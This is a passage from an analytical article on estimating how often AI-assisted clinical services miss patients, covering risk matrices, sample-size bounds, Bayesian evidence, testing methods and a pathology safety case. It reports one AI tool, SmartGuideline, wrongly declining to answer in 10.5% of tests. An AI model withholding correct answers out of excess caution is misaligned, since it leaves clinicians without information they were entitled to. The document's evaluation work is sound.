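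The NPSA recommends using frequency whenever an assessor can identify one. A frequency shows a hospital's board roughly how many missed patients to expect, but it depends on the size of the service. A clinic that made 400 calls a year with the same software would miss about one patient a year and could rate the hazard "unlikely", although its barriers would be no better. The log should therefore record both the miss rate per patient with a symptom, which describes the barriers, and the expected number of missed patients a year, which describes the risk to the hospital's patients. The quantitative example in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* states the unit for its probability range, "per year on one site".

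Clear units would not fix every problem with matrices. The risk analyst Tony Cox made the best-known case against them. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who still recommends matrices for some purposes, summarises Cox's objections. One is range compression, which means that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks. In the table above, for example, 14 and 76 missed patients get the same score.

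A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. On the Lincolnshire percentages, a major harm with a probability of 0.9% scores 4 × 2 = 8, and a moderate harm with a probability of 1.1% scores 3 × 3 = 9. If a major harm is ten times as bad as a moderate one, the major harm is about eight times as large a risk, despite its lower score. In hospitals, more severe hazards are often less frequent, and Cox showed that decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random when hazards follow this pattern.

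Assessors can also lower a score by splitting a hazard into several log entries. If the 26 missed patients were spread evenly over five symptoms and each symptom had its own entry, every entry would have a rate of 0.52% and a score of 8. None would reach the committee that reviews scores of 12, though the hospital would still miss 26 patients.

People add further errors when they choose a level. One known flaw is "centering bias", the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, according to JPT's *Risk management*, a petroleum engineering magazine article that examined 30 papers using risk matrices. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of responses on five-point scales were 3 or 4. If assessors behave this way, they use little more than two levels of a five-level scale.

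Verbal definitions don't solve the problem either. Budescu, Broomell and Po found that people interpreted verbal likelihoods very differently even when they had guidelines on what the words meant, according to Eight to Late. They studied the wording of climate reports, and trained safety officers may agree more closely than ordinary readers. But the NHS scale's definition of "low" leaves more room for interpretation than the climate terms, which came with numerical ranges.

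Talbot defends risk matrices as a way to get timely results from a group in a workshop and to present complicated information concisely. He attributes misleading ratings partly to assessors who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. Even *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which sides with Cox, acknowledges that matrices are simple to use and that people recommend them when there is little or no data.

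That defence is reasonable for a hospital that is about to start a telephone service and must decide which of 40 hazards to look at first. It is weaker once the service has made a few thousand calls, because the hospital then has counts, and converting them to a score from 1 to 5 discards most of the information. The hospital can still use the matrix to decide which committee sees a hazard, provided the log also contains the counts.

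### How many patients a claim requires

Suppose a hospital tests all its barriers together on n patients who have a red-flag symptom, and every one of them gets a referral. If the true joint miss rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

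p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean test on 300 patients supports a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, and a clean test on 3,000 supports "below 0.1%". (The bound is one-sided. The exact intervals for recall left 2.5% at each end, and by that standard the numerator would be about 3.7.)

Only patients with a symptom count toward the evidence. If one caller in ten has a symptom, the hospital needs about 3,000 calls to claim "below 1%" and 30,000 to claim "below 0.1%". At 10,000 calls a year, the stronger claim would take three years without a miss.

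If the test does find misses, the hospital can still support the claim, but with more patients:

| Misses found | Patients with a symptom needed for "below 1%" | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,990 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,730 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,280 |

The hospital should choose the number of patients in advance. If it keeps adding patients until the result looks good enough, the bound no longer has 95% confidence.

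A very good service can easily fail the smallest of these tests. A service with a true miss rate of 0.2% would miss at least one of 300 patients 45% of the time, so a hospital that expects to pass should plan for a larger sample. The test is better at detecting a bad service. A service with a miss rate of 2.6%, as in the corrected running calculation, would miss about eight of 300 patients on average, and the chance of it missing none would be less than one in 2,000.

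The MHRA's workshop report includes test results for SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines. In 333 tests, SmartGuideline produced no major hallucinations, which are false statements that could affect a clinical decision. GPT-4o, a general language model, produced 6 in 80. By the rule of three, the upper bound on SmartGuideline's rate of major hallucinations is 3/333, or 0.9%, as long as the test questions resemble those that clinicians ask.

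But in 35 of the 333 tests (10.5%), SmartGuideline wrongly replied that it lacked the information to answer. The developers had made it so cautious about false statements that it withheld correct ones, and they revised it after the workshop. Tests can therefore find no errors of one kind and many of another. For the telephone service, it is safest to count a miss whenever a patient with a red-flag symptom gets no timely referral, whatever the cause. A narrower definition might leave out calls that broke off halfway.

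### What earlier evidence can add

Most hospitals cannot wait for thousands of calls before they rate a hazard, but they may have other evidence, such as trials of an earlier version or results from another hospital. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with new test results. It starts from a prior distribution, which is the probability assigned to each possible miss rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

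Nobody knows the shape of the prior distribution, and for rare failures the shape can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the assessment of safety-critical software, requires only that the assessor state a confidence θ that the miss rate is no higher than some small value ε. The method then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that statement.

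Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the miss rate is at most b, which is larger than ε. In the least favourable case, the miss rate is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise lies just above b. A rate just above b makes the claim false but is also the false value most likely to produce a clean test. After n patients without a miss:

confidence in the claim = θ × (1 − ε)^n / [θ × (1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ) × (1 − b)^n]

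The table shows how many patients this requires for 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, if the earlier evidence concerns a rate of 0.1%.

| Earlier confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Patients with a symptom, none missed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 479 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Good earlier evidence can thus replace much of the test, while an assessor with little trust in the system needs more than the 299 patients from the rule of three. The comparison is loose because 95% means something different in each method. In the rule of three, it is how often the procedure gives a valid bound, whereas in the Bayesian method it is the assessor's confidence in the claim about this service.

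Under this method, testing adds no confidence if the earlier evidence concerns the same rate as the claim. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the miss rate is at most 1% and has no evidence about lower rates. With ε equal to b, the formula still gives 80% confidence after any number of clean tests, because the least favourable distribution puts the rate either at 1% or barely above it, and no test can distinguish the two. To benefit from testing, the assessor needs a reason to think the service is considerably better than the claim requires.

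The method also can't supply θ. Entering 90% reduces the test to 83 patients, whether that figure comes from good trial data or a developer's optimism. The trials of Dora, for example, found no case of the most serious complications, but they used other versions, so an assessor would have to argue how much confidence those results support for a new version. Patients who contributed to θ also can't be counted again in n.

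### Testing all the barriers together

These bounds apply to the joint miss rate, so the test has to include every barrier as it operates in the service. But dangerous cases are rare, and normally nobody finds out which patients the barriers missed. Four kinds of test deal with these problems in different ways.

The hospital can seed errors instead of waiting for rare cases. Actors call the service, describe symptoms in words the classifier is known to have missed, and answer the confirmation questions. The service then handles the call as usual. Staff count how many actors get a referral, then cancel the bookings. The reviewers should know that some calls are tests, but not which ones.

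This measures how often confirmation and review fail on patients whom the classifier has missed. By the chain rule, the joint miss rate is that failure rate multiplied by the classifier's miss rate. If the classifier misses at most 10% of patients, the joint rate stays below 1% as long as the later barriers fail on less than 10% of those misses. A run of 29 test calls without a failure would be enough to support that, since a 10% failure rate would produce such a run just under 5% of the time (0.9^29). In the running calculation, the later barriers fail on 26% of the classifier's misses, so the chance of 29 successes in a row would be about one in 6,000.

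The saving is large because the hospital measures the common event and the rare one separately, without assuming that the barriers are independent. If each limit has 95% confidence, though, the confidence that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. Scripted calls also leave out patients who don't recognise their symptom, and the scripts have to be as hard to interpret as the real misses.

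In parallel running, clinicians telephone every patient as before for a trial period, while the automated service makes its own calls. This tests the service on real patients and keeps them safe, because the clinician's decision stands. At five minutes each, 3,000 calls take 250 hours of clinicians' time. These calls can also reveal very few concerns. In the Dutch study of Dora, clinicians who telephoned patients separately found a concern in only one of 87.

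The order of the calls matters too. A patient who has answered questions about floaters may start to notice them and report them on the second call, which would make it look as if the first call had missed them. The hospital can vary the order to check for this. But neither call will detect a symptom that the patient plays down both times.

**Follow-up of discharged patients.** Staff can find some of these cases by checking hospital records to see whether patients whom the service cleared needed unplanned treatment in the following weeks. When Higham and colleagues did this for Dora, they found 4 such patients among 767 (0.5%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

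A count from records leaves out patients who went to another hospital or put up with their symptoms at home. It also includes complications that began after the call and so could not have been detected during it. Follow-up calls to a random sample of the group would help separate these cases, if the caller asks when the symptoms started.

A hospital can estimate what share of the calls its service cleared were misclassified by reviewing a random sample of them. Lawyers do the same when they use software to search millions of documents for relevant ones. They can't read everything the software rejects, so they draw a random sample of the rejected documents and count the relevant ones. They call the share of relevant documents among those rejected "elusion", and the hospital can use the same measure for its cleared calls.

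In the running calculation, the classifier clears 8,500 calls, and the later barriers find 74 of the 100 patients it missed. If those barriers refer nobody else, about 8,400 calls remain cleared, including 26 from missed patients, so elusion is 0.3%.

If the hospital checks 300 of these calls, it has about a 40% chance of finding no missed patients. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1% for elusion, but this wouldn't show that the hospital missed fewer than 1% of patients with a symptom. An elusion of 1% would mean 84 missed patients among the 8,400 cleared calls. The hospital has referred 974 patients with a symptom, so it could have missed 84 of 1,058, or 8%. To show that the share is no more than 1%, it would have to rule out more than about 10 missed patients, or 0.12% of the cleared calls. It would need to check about 2,500 calls and find no missed patients, which would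 take some 210 hours.

Elusion is 100% minus the negative predictive value, so an assessor who records an elusion rate in the log as a miss rate makes the same mistake as one who uses a negative predictive value.

The bound also assumes that the check finds every miss in the sample. If it finds only a share d of them, the calculated bound must be divided by d. With the 25% detection rate from Ratwani's simulations, a sample of 300 calls with no misses found would support only "elusion below 4%". A clinician who telephones the patients in the sample, or examines their eyes, will find more misses than a clinician who listens to the recordings. To estimate d, a hospital could use recordings for most of the sample and examine the patients in a random part of it.

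For a new service, seeded errors probably give the most information for the money, since the hospital can afford 29 calls before launch. They can't show how real patients behave, so the hospital would still need one of the other tests after launch. Follow-up through hospital records is probably the best choice for that, because it can reveal problems that patients never mentioned and doesn't require paying for extra eye examinations.

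### What an update makes obsolete

All these results describe the version the hospital tested. If the developers retrain the classifier, its measured recall is out of date, and so is the share of its misses that it marks as uncertain, which review coverage depends on. The joint miss rate is then out of date too. A new speech recogniser also affects the confirmation results and the transcripts that reviewers read.

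Other evidence stays valid after a software update. The share of callers with a red-flag symptom doesn't depend on the software, and neither does the share of missed patients who come to harm. Reviewers' detection rate is harder to judge, because the reviewing clinicians are the same but the new version may make less noticeable errors.

Frequent updates can make it impossible to support a claim of a low miss rate from live calls. Aftab's requirements for Hinata include retraining at least every quarter. A service that makes 10,000 calls a year would make 2,500 in a quarter, and about 250 of those patients would have a symptom. Even if the current version missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3/250, or 1.2%. The developers would replace that version before anyone could show from live calls that its miss rate was below 1%.

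Hospitals that use the same version could pool their results, provided they also organise review in the same way. The developers could also retrain less often. Otherwise, the hospital can repeat the seeded calls on every version and use the previous version's results as prior evidence in a Bayesian calculation, giving them less weight the more the software has changed. If the hospital reuses the same scripts each time, developers may end up training the classifier on them, and the scripts would then no longer represent the calls it misses.

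### What regulators ask for

Regulators have begun to ask for evidence that covers updates. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices get planned changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them and what risks they could introduce. A hospital could ask for the same information before it accepts an update, because a change the plan allows may still invalidate an entry in the hospital's hazard log.

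In Britain, participants in the MHRA's AI Airlock workshop proposed that manufacturers define an acceptable error rate before approval and monitor the actual rate afterwards, keeping careful records of which version was in use. They also wanted manufacturers to publish how often a model invents or omits information and under what conditions. The MHRA says the workshop report is not its formal policy, so a hospital can't rely on manufacturers to follow these proposals.

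Some participants also suggested sorting uses of language models into "no-go areas", "caution zones" and "safe zones". They put patient engagement in the safe zones. A telephone agent that chats with patients about their recovery could count as patient engagement, even though it also decides whose symptoms a clinician hears about. Sorting uses by the consequence of an error, as the participants did for the no-go areas, would be safer than sorting them by type of activity.

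Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and override the output. This addresses several reasons why review fails, but the ability to override errors doesn't show how often reviewers notice them. None of these measures specifies how many patients or test calls would justify a "low" rating.

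### A prostate-pathology system in use

A safety case for a system already in use at three NHS trusts shows how far current practice is from such numbers. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Paige Prostate Suite, which examines digital images of biopsy slides and marks those that look suspicious for cancer. A pathologist makes the diagnosis and can click a button to see the software's result. Two of the paper's seven authors have worked for the manufacturer.

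The team identified eight hazards. A false negative occurs when the software passes a slide with cancer as clear. The team rated its probability as "low" and its severity as "significant", which means death or permanent harm. In the team's matrix, this combination is a "moderate" risk, which the team considered acceptable. The definition of a moderate risk mentions only "non-serious injury", so the low probability rating put a possible death in a category that doesn't cover it.

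"Low" here means "Unlikely to happen, rare, remote". The hazard log also gives false positives this rating, an example of range compression, although Jia and colleagues note that they are more probable than false negatives because the manufacturer tuned the software to miss few cancers. The team had too little data from routine use to calculate how often either error occurs, and acknowledges that its analysis is mainly qualitative. The paper gives real patient examples of some hazards, including a benign slide that the software marked as cancer, but none of a false negative.

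The team did avoid one of the problems with Hinata's rating. The team rated how often the software would go wrong before a clinician intervened, so it did not lower the probability by assuming that pathologists would catch the errors. The "low" rating therefore describes the software more than the people who check it, although the two aren't fully separated, because the barriers listed for false negatives include further laboratory tests and the instruction that pathologists make the final decision.

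Whether misses are counted per slide or per patient also matters. The software judges single slides, and a patient has several. If it misses cancer on one slide but finds it on another, the patient still gets the right diagnosis, so a miss rate per slide doesn't translate directly into a rate per patient. For patients with cancer on only one slide, the diagnosis depends on that slide alone.

For other hospitals, the most useful part of the safety case is a column that compares each hazard with the manufacturer's original log. One hospital removed patients' identities before it sent slides to the software, which created a new way for results to be assigned to the wrong patient. Its IT staff added a unique link for each patient to prevent this. Jia and colleagues concluded that the new barrier and the new risk roughly cancelled out, and left the overall rating unchanged. An assessor who looked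 only at the list of barriers would have seen an extra one and might have lowered the rating.

The software highlights the single most suspicious spot it finds on a slide. In an earlier study, a pathologist changed a correct cancer diagnosis to benign because the software had flagged the right slide but highlighted a harmless spot. The manufacturer later added a map of all suspicious areas, and the team lowered its rating for this hazard. Jia and colleagues say they would have to raise the severity again if pathologists came to rely on the highlighted spot and searched the rest of the tissue less carefully.

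To detect such a change, they propose that hospitals record every software output with the pathologist's final decision and the reasons for any disagreement, and audit these records regularly. The records would supply the missing frequencies, except for cancers that both the software and the pathologist missed. To find those, a hospital would need second readings or later diagnoses. But the monitoring system is still future work, and the safety argument marks all the evidence for its lowest-level claims as "to be developed".
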